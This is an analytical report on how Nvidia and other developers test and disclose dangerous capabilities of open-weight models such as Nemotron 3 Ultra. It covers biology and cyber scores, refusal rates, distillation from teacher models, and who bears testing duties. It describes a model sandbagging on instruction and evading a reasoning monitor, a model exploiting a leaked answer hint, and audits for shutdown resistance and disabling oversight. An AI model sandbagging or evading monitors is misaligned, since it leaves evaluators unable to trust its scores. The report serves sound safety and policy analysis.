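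A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since the first version may have been based on the wrong obstacle. Anthropic also discloses revisions in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists new thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research among its recent policy changes. Still, if a threshold changes between two models, the statement that neither crossed it is weaker evidence about progress than it appears.

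OpenAI's biological thresholds for the Critical level are also provisional. It chose most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says setting them was difficult. For the lower threshold, High, OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be too easy to distinguish between current models, and it hasn't yet confirmed the High rating with new laboratory studies of uplift.

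Tests can also leak information about their answers. In a protein test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to pick which of five candidates would bind to a target, and was not told how many would. Some versions of Astra inferred that only one would, because the phrase "single_true" appeared in a setting they could read.

A more serious problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI didn't find Astra sandbagging on its own, but concedes that it probably couldn't catch the model reliably if Astra tried. Interpreting any low score in the card as low capability therefore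 depends partly on assuming that the model was trying.

Outside testers provide a useful check, but the labs decide when they get access and for how long. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. It had limited time, couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether the model evades monitors successfully. OpenAI also publishes only a summary of its safeguards report. It has a good reason, since some details would help attackers, but outsiders can't check the final judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

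### How Nvidia compares

The table summarises what each developer reported about its own model. "No result found" has the same meaning as before.

| Developer and model | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy | Testing without safeguards | Outside testers | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not (chemical and biological) | At least equal to Mythos 5.1 on reported tests | Far from replacing researchers | Yes, in agent tests | Frontier Design, METR and others | Yes |
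| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | High, not Critical (chemical and biological) | Critical | Below High | Yes, including a helpful-only version | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Below o3 after malicious training (biology) | Below o3 after malicious training | Not in the worst-case study | Yes, after training refusals away | Outside experts reviewed the method | Yes |
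| Amazon, Nova Premier | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold | No, filters active in several tests | Nemesys, METR | Yes |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Below threshold, with radiological uplift | Below threshold | Below threshold | No, safeguards active in the uplift study | Nemesys, METR | Yes |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | No result found | No result found | No result found | No result found | None reported | None |

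Nvidia reports far less dangerous-capability testing than Anthropic and OpenAI, but comparing it only with them would be a little unfair. Ultra was roughly level with other open models, so Nvidia had no obvious need for a 41-hour attack on a browser or a set of tasks about novel viruses. A company can reasonably spend less on testing a model that trails the frontier.

Nvidia's gap with Amazon is harder to excuse. Amazon's five automated CBRN tests contain only about 2,900 questions, so running them would have added modestly to Nvidia's own benchmarking of Ultra. Amazon tied its reports to commitments it made around the 2025 Paris summit, and Nvidia had made a similar promise by joining the Seoul commitments just before that summit. Nvidia also had more reason to test before release, because it can add filters only to the copies of Ultra that it hosts. When Nemesys found radiological uplift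 in Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon could add filters because the model ran on its own servers.

Amazon's reports aren't especially rigorous, and their conclusions favour Amazon, but they include figures that outsiders can dispute. A reader can object that 0.29 on VCT is close to OpenAI's warning mark, or that Nova Premier answered 44 questions it should have refused. Nvidia hasn't published comparable figures for Ultra that outsiders could use to criticise or defend it.

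It is unclear whether Nvidia reports less than most other open-weight developers or about as little. OpenAI's gpt-oss study shows that a developer can test for the worst case before release, but OpenAI is a frontier lab with unusual resources, and one example doesn't establish a norm. The table has no rows for the 2026 models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba or Meta (Muse Glimmer). It would be fair to mark their tests as unreported only after reading each company's model cards and technical reports in full, as was done for Nvidia.

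## Whose job is the testing when a model is built on someone else's weights or outputs?

Nvidia could answer some criticism of its reporting by pointing to tests done by the original model's developer. If Meta had already checked whether a model helps people plan a biological attack, Nvidia might reasonably see no need to repeat the work after adapting that model. This defence applies only to Nemotron models that started from another company's weights, and it weakens the more Nvidia changes those weights.

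### How much Nvidia takes from other developers

Nvidia has pretrained its main text models since August 2025. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, was trained on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI* describes earlier Nemotrons as often building on open models such as Llama. This is true of the Llama-Nemotron line, but Nvidia pretrained Nemotron-4 340B, which came before it.

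Nvidia started Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning from its own Nemotron 3 models. It then trained each on a trillion tokens to imitate the next larger Nemotron, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Because the starting weights were its own, Nvidia had no upstream developer to rely on for testing.

Nvidia still builds some smaller models on other developers' weights. It made Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a November 2026 model for voice assistants, game characters and robots, by further training Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Mistral-Nemotron has the Nemotron name, but the French company Mistral produced it and Nvidia only optimised it. The card, NVIDIA's *mistral-nemotron* (2025), states that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA".

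| Model | Starting weights | Outside models whose outputs Nvidia used in training include |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia's own | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and gpt-oss models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | Gemma 4, for translated text |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Google's Gemma 4 E4B | None for supervised fine-tuning, a stage Nvidia skipped |

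So Nvidia depends on other developers' outputs much more widely than on their weights.

### What Meta tested in Llama 3.1 405B

Relying on an upstream developer's testing is easiest to justify for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, because Meta had run uplift studies on the model Nvidia started from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one study on chemical and biological weapons and another on cyberattacks. Neither covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

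In the weapons study, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant science or operations, and others had a moderate amount. The control teams could use the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, consult a preloaded collection of scientific papers and run code. Each plan had to cover acquiring, producing, weaponizing and delivering the agent. Experts scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success.

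The teams with Llama 3 didn't do significantly better, whether they used the 405B or the 70B model and whether the scenario was chemical or biological. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

This was fairly strong evidence for its time. Meta measured people's performance instead of exam scores, and it gave the model tools that a real attacker would probably have. The main weakness is that a written plan doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out in a laboratory.

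The cyber study involved 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither group gained significantly from the model.

With 31 people in each half, the study could detect only large effects. Suppose that half of the novices complete a given step without the model. If the two stages are treated as separate groups, the standard error of the difference between them is

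√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 31 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points

A true uplift of 20 points would therefore look insignificant more than half the time. But people always used Llama in the second stage, after some practice, which should have made it look slightly more helpful than it was.

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 models could attack a system on their own. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on its cyber tests, describes a simulated ransomware attack in which the models ran commands from one machine against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. They had to scan the network, identify a flaw, exploit it and then act inside the server. The models scanned reasonably well, but their attempts to exploit a flaw failed.

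### Which of Meta's findings still hold for Ultra

Nvidia first made the 405B model smaller. Its engineers built many versions of each block, for example by removing the attention step or shrinking the feed-forward layers, and trained every version to imitate the original block. An optimisation program then chose one version of each block so that the whole model would meet a speed target. To repair the damage from combining the chosen blocks, the engineers trained the model on 65 billion tokens to imitate the original, and on another 88 billion tokens of ordinary text.

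This left the model about as capable as Meta's. *Llama-Nemotron* reports 88.1 on the MMLU exam, compared with 88.6 for the original, and 88.4 on HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 86.0. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 69.6 to 80.4. If Nvidia had stopped there, it could reasonably have cited Meta's studies, perhaps with a quick check of biology and hacking skills.

But Nvidia then trained the model to reason. The fine-tuning data for the Llama-Nemotron family included about 709,000 science examples and 992,000 programming examples with worked reasoning. Nvidia followed this with reinforcement learning, which its engineers consider crucial for a student model to outperform its teacher. Together, these stages raised Ultra's score on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, to 32.6 points above that of Meta's model.

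| Meta's finding on the 405B model | What changed in Ultra | Can a reader rely on it for Ultra? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant help in planning chemical or biological attacks | Large gain in graduate-level science | No, because the people in the study used a much weaker scientist |
| Insignificant help to human hackers | Heavy training in programming and reasoning | Probably not |
| Failed to exploit flaws on its own | Longer reasoning, and training in tool use | Unknown, but cheap to check |

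These all fail to carry over because a model in which testers found no danger can still become dangerous with further training. A finding of danger would have carried over much better. If Meta had found that the 405B model gave novices serious help, it would have been sensible to assume Ultra did too, because Ultra kept most of that model's knowledge and then learned more.

Nvidia cites Meta's paper as the source of the starting models but doesn't mention the paper's uplift studies when describing how it built Ultra. A reader of Nvidia's paper would have to know about Meta's studies already and judge how far to trust them.

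Repeating the weapons study would have been expensive because it required teams of people and expert graders. The hacking test would have been easier to repeat because Meta had published its code. Nvidia could have run it on both the 405B model and Ultra and published the results. Even if Ultra had also failed to exploit a flaw, readers would have learned that reasoning training hadn't solved this problem.

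### Can a model learn dangerous skills from another model's outputs?

Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on the outputs of many other models but was not built on another model's weights. NVIDIA's model card, *nemotron-3-ultra-550b-a55b* (2026), lists 226 datasets and often names the models that generated them.

| Outside model | What it produced for Nemotron 3 Ultra | Amount listed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with Mistral-NeMo 12B | Synthetic web text for pretraining | 415.8 billion tokens |
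| DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Mathematics solutions and proofs | about 4.5 million examples |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K2 | Science questions, answers and reasoning | about 2.9 million examples |
| GLM-5 | Conversations | about 1.3 million examples |
| gpt-oss-120b | Work by coding agents | about 0.9 million examples |
| MiniMax-M2 | Search tasks | about 7,000 examples |

The last five amounts combine related datasets or round the card's figures. The card also lists search training data from an outside supplier that used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, so closed models contributed too.

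Of the open teachers, gpt-oss has the most directly relevant published results, which come from OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study. Readers would have to check the reports from the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax to see whether they published comparable results for these exact versions. Nvidia's card doesn't report or cite dangerous-capability results for any teacher, so anyone assessing Ultra has to gather them independently.

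Even a complete record wouldn't settle the question. Suppose a weapons task requires a score of at least 50 in both biology and laboratory planning (all numbers here are invented). One teacher scores 60 and 30, and another scores 30 and 60, so neither can do the task. A student that learns most of what each teacher knows could score 55 on both and so be able to do it. Tests of the teachers would miss this because only the student has both skills at the required level.

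Nvidia has good evidence that ordinary skills pass from teacher to student. Most of Llama-Nemotron Ultra's gain on GPQA Diamond came from training on worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to imitate the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Super scored 51.78% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra, with less than a quarter as many active parameters. Imitation explains only part of that result, because Nvidia also trained Super on software repositories and agent sessions.

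Researchers have looked for the same effect with weapons. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a way to measure how much frontier models improve weaker ones on eight chemical-weapons tasks.

How much dangerous capability a student model can gain from a teacher model's outputs probably depends on what the teacher writes. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia had Gemma 4 translate English documents into Indian languages, with instructions to preserve the facts. Translation mostly makes existing knowledge available in another language. A teacher that reasons through chemistry problems can pass on its method as well as its answers, and the student can apply that method to other problems.

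Student models also pick up unwanted behaviours. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 4 on several teachers' data made it better at using tools over long conversations, but also wordier and worse at conversation. Nvidia dropped that stage. While making Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia found that some teachers' answers favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed those answers with keyword filters.

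Nvidia therefore already takes responsibility for some of what its teacher models pass on. It also used a small guard model to exclude harmful text from the training data. Neither filter would catch a harmless-looking chemistry lesson that improves the student model's general chemistry ability, which only a test of the finished student can measure.

The card lists a dataset titled "Synthetic Malicious Code and Agentic Security". Nvidia doesn't disclose which models produced it or explain what it teaches. It may well teach Ultra to recognise and refuse malicious code, but the title alone isn't enough to confirm this. Testing a teacher model wouldn't cover what Ultra learned from the dataset.

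### What Nvidia asks of the people who use its models

Nvidia's cards describe trustworthy AI as "a shared responsibility" and ask developers to check that the model suits their industry and intended use, and that it "addresses unforeseen product misuse". The same passage appears in the cards for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained, and Mistral-Nemotron, which it didn't. The passage doesn't distinguish what Nvidia should test in its own model from what it expects Mistral to test.

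This division of labour is sensible for risks that depend on the product. A hospital that deploys Ultra knows what its staff will ask and which records the model can reach, while Nvidia doesn't. Nvidia also usefully warns deployers in the Ultra card that heavy training to follow instructions makes the model more susceptible to jailbreaks and to instructions planted in what it reads. In an agent without proper security controls, this could let an attacker run code remotely, according to Nvidia.

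It makes much less sense for weapons, because someone planning an attack can download Ultra without going through the hospital. That person is then the "developer" whom Nvidia asks, in the card, to prevent misuse.

Licences used to give Nvidia a little more leverage over users. The Llama-Nemotron models came under the NVIDIA Open Model License. Under 2025 versions of that licence, a user who disabled a guardrail in a model could lose the right to use the model. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes under the more permissive OpenMDW-1.1, and its card only advises against removing guardrails "without a substantially similar guardrail appropriate for your use case".

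The licence change removes little protection in practice, since neither licence could stop a determined attacker. The older clause mattered more for companies, which have legal and reputational reasons to comply. The change is better evidence of how Nvidia assigns responsibility than of how safe its models are, because the company now relies on downstream developers' judgement where it once set a rule.

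### What Inflection AI and AI21 changed

Two companies that adapted Nemotron models described what they did in an October 2026 announcement carried by Business News This Week. The announcement comes from Alice, which sells safety data and red-teaming, so the results are company claims. Alice, its two customers and Nvidia all benefit from good results.

Inflection AI, which makes the conversational assistant Pi, fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super and was worried about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and users forming unhealthy attachments. Alice wrote more than 20 realistic personas, including vulnerable people and deliberate manipulators, and used them in long conversations with the model. After Inflection fine-tuned on the resulting data, Pi's "alignment score" rose by 30%, and the model refused unnecessarily 1.6% of the time. The announcement doesn't define the score or specify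 whether the 30% is in percentage points or a proportional increase.

AI21, an Israeli developer of language models, further trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to resist indirect prompt injection, using simulated environments that rewarded the model for resisting an attack and still finishing the user's task. According to Alice, resilience rose by 41 points, to a level competitive with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, the model Nvidia released scored at most 59 before this training. That would be a serious weakness in a model sold for agents, although nobody can interpret the number properly without the benchmark and its attacks.

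Alice published its claim one day after Nvidia released Super VL, so AI21 presumably had access before the release. Nvidia can evidently let outsiders work with a model early, and it could do the same for a biosecurity or hacking evaluator.

Both projects show what downstream developers can do well. They found problems close to their products and trained against them. Ori Goshen, AI21's co-founder, said that "owning a model means owning how it fails, not only what it can do." His company's work addressed the failures. As Alice describes the projects, neither tested whether Nemotron could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, and nobody in the announcement claims to have measured the model's dangerous capabilities.

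### Who should run the tests?

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has, or could develop, enough information and capability to act constructively, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. They wrote the rule mainly for developers of large general-purpose models. It is a useful starting point because it assigns work according to who is able to do it rather than whose name is on the model.

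There is a strong case that **the developer that trained the base model** should test first, because pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and one careful study can inform everyone who builds on the weights. Without Meta's studies, for example, Nvidia and everyone else adapting the 405B model would have started with no uplift evidence. The base developer also usually has the most money and expertise.

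A base developer can't test changes that don't exist yet. Meta published its studies in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were used to train much of Ultra's reasoning, came out in January 2025. Meta would have given a better warning if it had trained the 405B model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. But it would have been limited to 2024 methods, which couldn't have included lessons from R1.

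**The developer that last changed the model** knows what it changed and is the only one that can test the final version before release. By this reasoning, Nvidia should test Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia's framework, published a few months after Ultra, also calls for a new risk assessment when someone significantly modifies a component.

The duty to test needs a threshold so that it covers only changes that matter. Thousands of people fine-tune open models, and a shop that teaches a model its returns policy shouldn't have to hire experts to test it for dangerous biological capabilities.

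Training compute is one candidate, and the EU uses it in its guidance on modified models. But it can miss real gains. Meta pretrained the 405B model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the compute for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. For the 153 billion tokens that Nvidia used to repair Ultra after compression, the share is

(253 billion × 153 billion) ÷ (405 billion × 15.6 trillion) ≈ 0.6%

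This 0.6% doesn't include running the teacher or the later reasoning training, but it was enough to put the model almost 11 points ahead of Meta's on the mathematics benchmark. A better threshold would use ordinary benchmarks that developers already run. If scores in science, programming or agent tasks rose by more than a few points, the developer would repeat the dangerous-capability tests. Ultra's gain on GPQA Diamond would have triggered a new test under any sensible version of this rule.

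**The company that deploys the model** knows the users, tools and filters and can watch what happens, so it should do much of the testing for injected instructions, bad medical advice and unhealthy attachment. But an attacker seeking a mass-casualty weapon can run the weights privately, where nobody else can test the deployment. Whoever publishes the weights is therefore the last party who can test for that risk while the results could still change the decision to release.

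Barrett and colleagues' rule also makes Nvidia responsible for testing most Nemotron models. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, chose its teachers, holds its training records and has the chips to test it. No upstream company has tested its weights, and few downstream companies could test them as well as Nvidia. Nvidia was best placed to run the tests, and neither the model's 2026 release under a permissive licence nor the phrase "shared responsibility" changes that.

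Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is a harder case, and Nvidia can reasonably do much less testing on it. Google pretrained the model, which runs in about 4 GB of memory, and Nvidia trained it mainly to follow instructions, format its answers and use tools. Nvidia compared it with Gemma 4 E4B on 21 benchmarks, none of which tests dangerous capabilities. The largest gains included resolving conflicting instructions, where the score rose from 67.0 to 84.8, and completing multi-step tasks with tools, where it rose from 38.5 to 55.1. There is little reason to expect that this training taught it any virology. A proportionate check would be to give both models one biology exam and one set of hacking challenges, with refusals removed, and publish the differences. If Bolt did no better than Gemma, Nvidia could rely on whatever tests Google had published for the original.

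## What is known about how dangerous the Nemotron models could be?

Only one outside developer appears to have published dangerous-capability scores for a Nemotron model. The AI company Reflection gave Nemotron 3 Ultra and 11 other open models the same biology tests as Beam, its first open-weight model, and reported the results in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On hard questions about biological research, Ultra scored well above the average PhD biologist and about the same as several other open models.

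No government institute appears to have published a test of any Nemotron model, and Reflection's written results include no cyber or autonomy score for Ultra. Anyone judging those dangers has to reason from similar models, which is more reliable for some skills than for others.

### Biology scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra

Reflection ran each test three times per model, with every model at its highest reasoning setting. The expert figures come from SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra.

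| Test | Ultra | Beam | Best of 13 models | Score that beats the average expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology (96 research questions) | 37.5% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (100 questions) | 48.3% or more | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (200 questions) | 43.2% or more | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| DNA screening evasion (10 agent tasks) | 25.1% | 27.9% | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | — |

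Reflection's text gives Ultra's exact score on two of these tests. For the other two, it gives the range across all 13 models, so the number before "or more" is the lowest score any model got.

In World-Class Biology, the model writes free-form answers to research scenarios, and a jury of three other models grades them against an expert's rubric. With 96 questions, the standard error is roughly 3 to 5 points, depending on how similar a model's three attempts at each question are, so Ultra's score is indistinguishable from those of Beam, GLM-5.3 (37.5%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (38.2%). Kimi K3's 10-point lead is probably not due to chance.

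The screening task is closer to a step in an attack. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against databases of dangerous sequences, and the agent had to alter a sequence so that it passed such a check but the original could still be recovered. Ultra came twelfth of 13 models. Nobody ordered any DNA, and ten tasks are too few to rank models closely, but the result does not suggest that Ultra is unusually good at this.

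Nvidia had no part in running these tests, but Reflection has an interest in the results. Its model competes with Nemotron, and it is also a partner in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance and a contributor to Model Risk Bench, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. All three jury models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the models tested. Reflection tested the rival models as their developers released them and didn't train them to be more dangerous, so the scores are a minimum for what an attacker could get. Refusals probably lowered scores only slightly on World-Class Biology, where Beam's refusal rate of 4.9% was the second highest.

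### Refusals and planted instructions

Reflection also ran content-safety tests, which give refusal figures that Nvidia hasn't published. It used human-written conversations, about half of them adversarial, and counted how often each model refused a harmful request or redirected the user to something safe.

| Subject of the harmful request | Ultra | Beam | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
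| Biological weapons | 67.1% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 52.4% | 57.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 79.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% | 61.6% | 66.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 68.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 55.1% | 58.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 82.8% | 88.9% | 81.2% | 69.9% | 71.7% |

Ultra refuses more than the Chinese models in the table but still attempts about a third of the biological and nuclear requests. It refused far less often on a separate SecureBio set of 398 high-risk biology prompts, where every model except Muse Glimmer, Beam and gpt-oss-120b refused 35.9% or fewer. The gap between Ultra's two biology figures probably comes from the prompts, since SecureBio's set includes 149 questions about legitimate research that someone could exploit.

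Ultra was also fairly easy to misuse as an agent. In a test that excluded CBRN and cyber harms, Reflection put models at a point in a task where the next step was harmful. Ultra took that step in 7.3% of cases, the highest rate of the 13 models. When a simulated user pressed for harmful actions over many turns, Ultra complied in 44.1% of cases, compared with 14.5% for Beam and 7.0% for Kimi K3.

Ultra's results on resisting planted instructions were much better, but this may be partly because an agent that often fails at its own tasks is also likely to fail at an attacker's. With no added defence, attackers succeeded in 1.2% of 949 attempts on one benchmark and 4.6% of 560 on another. With no attack under way, Ultra completed only 60.8% of the ordinary tasks on the first benchmark and 21.7% on the second, where every other model completed at least 63%. Reflection ran the models in Mirror,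 its own agent software, which may have suited Ultra badly.

### Estimating cyber skill from similar models

Reflection also used Mirror for its cyber tests. It gave models 50 private hacking challenges from the security company Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. The two strongest models solved 31, and the others solved between 6 and 30. Reflection claims that Beam beat all Western open models, but doesn't give a separate score for Ultra in the text.

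The best public evidence on open models' hacking skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used two kinds of test:

- **Narrow tasks.** AISI gave each model 70 challenges in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each.
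- **Cyber ranges.** These are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. In "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. AISI's main estimate of the gap is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

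Kimi K3 then did better than both. In joint testing with AISI, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the test of flaws in the V8 engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained full control of the target on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot, K3's developer, has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

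Ultra's place among these models depends on how much weight one gives to general ability. NVIDIA describes Ultra's accuracy as "on-par" with other leading open models and compares its speed with that of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reported that the independent company Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra first among American open models but below DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

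If hacking skill followed that ranking, Ultra would be no better on short tasks than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI placed level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Nvidia released Ultra in June 2026, so it would have been at least about seven months behind the frontier. On long attacks, it would probably have stalled in the first third of "The Last Ones", as GLM-5.2 did. These are guesses from a ranking, and they could easily be off by several months in either direction.

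### How far a comparison can be trusted

Beam's results are a good reason for caution in using a model's World-Class Biology score to predict its rank on other biology tests. Among the same 13 models, Beam ranked first on the human pathogen test, third on a virology test, eighth on World-Class Biology and eleventh on both agent tasks.

Cyber has a similar problem. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, but on the cyber range "The Last Ones" it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model weaker than Opus 4.5 that Anthropic released seven months before V4-Pro. AISI can't tell whether models fail to progress on the ranges because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. It warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so the 4-to-7-month gap can't be assumed to apply to biology or autonomy.

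General benchmarks are therefore a reasonable guide to a model's broad scientific knowledge, but they are a poor guide to what it can do with tools over several hours or what it could learn through further training. An attacker can start from Ultra's base model, which scores higher than other public base models on several exams, and train it for a particular job. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which measures a coding model against Meta's safety framework, rates the model's cyber risk "moderate" because it did no better than other open models, but adds that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning.

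There is hardly any data on autonomy to compare. Reflection ran 320 audits per model, in which an automated auditor gave the model chances to resist shutdown, copy itself or disable oversight, but its text doesn't give a result for Ultra. The audits measure how often a model tries these things, not whether it would succeed.

### Do high biology scores turn into help in a laboratory?

The largest public trial suggests that a model's good exam scores can overstate how much it helps a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that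 model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and gave participants goals but no instructions.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

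The effect was weak partly because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task. Safety classifiers don't explain it, since none were running. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't settle the question for Ultra or any other 2026 model, partly because so few people finished. Suppose that AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard error of the difference would be

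√(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 ÷ 77) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

A true gain of 6.6 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so a trial of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

The models have also improved at the step that held participants back. One of Reflection's agent tasks is to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a target sequence, which is close to what the 2025 models got wrong. Eleven of the 13 open models solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. The task is done on a computer, and a novice would also have to keep cells alive, but these scores weaken the case for assuming that the 2025 result still holds.

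In a smaller study of newer models, Reflection gave twenty people without science backgrounds five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. K3 users averaged 6.6 and Beam users 0.4, but one K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the study can't establish this because nobody worked without a model. The many zeros do suggest that neither model makes planning easy.

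### Does testing matter when stronger open models already exist?

The best defence of releasing Ultra without published tests is that it adds little risk:

added risk = risk with Ultra available − risk with every other open model available

Nvidia could argue that attackers have no reason to want Ultra because they can download something better, but it doesn't do so in Ultra's technical report or model card. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already public, scores slightly higher on World-Class Biology and refuses far fewer harmful requests. Reflection uses this reasoning for Beam, which it rates "Limited" on all four dangers it assessed, meaning that the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.

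Nobody can recall the weights of either Ultra or DeepSeek, so Ultra adds little risk if DeepSeek is the stronger model. The permanence of Ultra's release matters if that comparison is wrong. For example, if somebody later finds that Ultra responds unusually well to a new training method, Nvidia can't undo the release.

The comparison can also go wrong by looking only at skill. AISI estimated that one run on its cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If failed attempts cost an attacker nothing else, then

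cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model can make attacks cheaper without being more capable than its rivals. Suppose that GLM-5.2 succeeded in 10% of attempts at some attack, at $460 per success. V4-Pro's attempts cost so much less that it would match that price with a success rate of about 0.26%. The advantage is smaller on a defended network, where failed attempts raise alarms, and a model that can never succeed is useless at any price. Cost may matter for Ultra, which Nvidia advertises as generating text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 in one setting.

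The argument that risk adds up across releases is stronger, and the 2026 models show how quickly this can happen. The best open model's average progress on "The Last Ones" rose from step 11 with GLM-5.2 in June to step 17 with Kimi K3 in July. A developer comparing its model with K3 can call a model that reaches step 17 harmless, although the same model would have been a clear advance a few weeks earlier. If developers judge models only against existing ones, the acceptable level rises with the field and no score is ever high enough to stop a release. Reflection also weighs other factors, including real-world barriers to misuse, but these don't limit how capable a released model can be.

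The strongest reply to the claim that "Ultra adds nothing" is that somebody has to measure Ultra's dangerous capabilities to know whether it's true. Reflection did part of that work for biology about five months after Nvidia released the weights, and the results mostly support the claim. For cyber, there is no published score to support it. A developer that relies on the existence of stronger open models can reasonably skip a large uplift trial, but not comparing its model with them. Reflection ran that comparison on 13 models for its first release, so the cost can't be a serious obstacle for Nvidia.

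### Nvidia is trying to make Nemotron better at security

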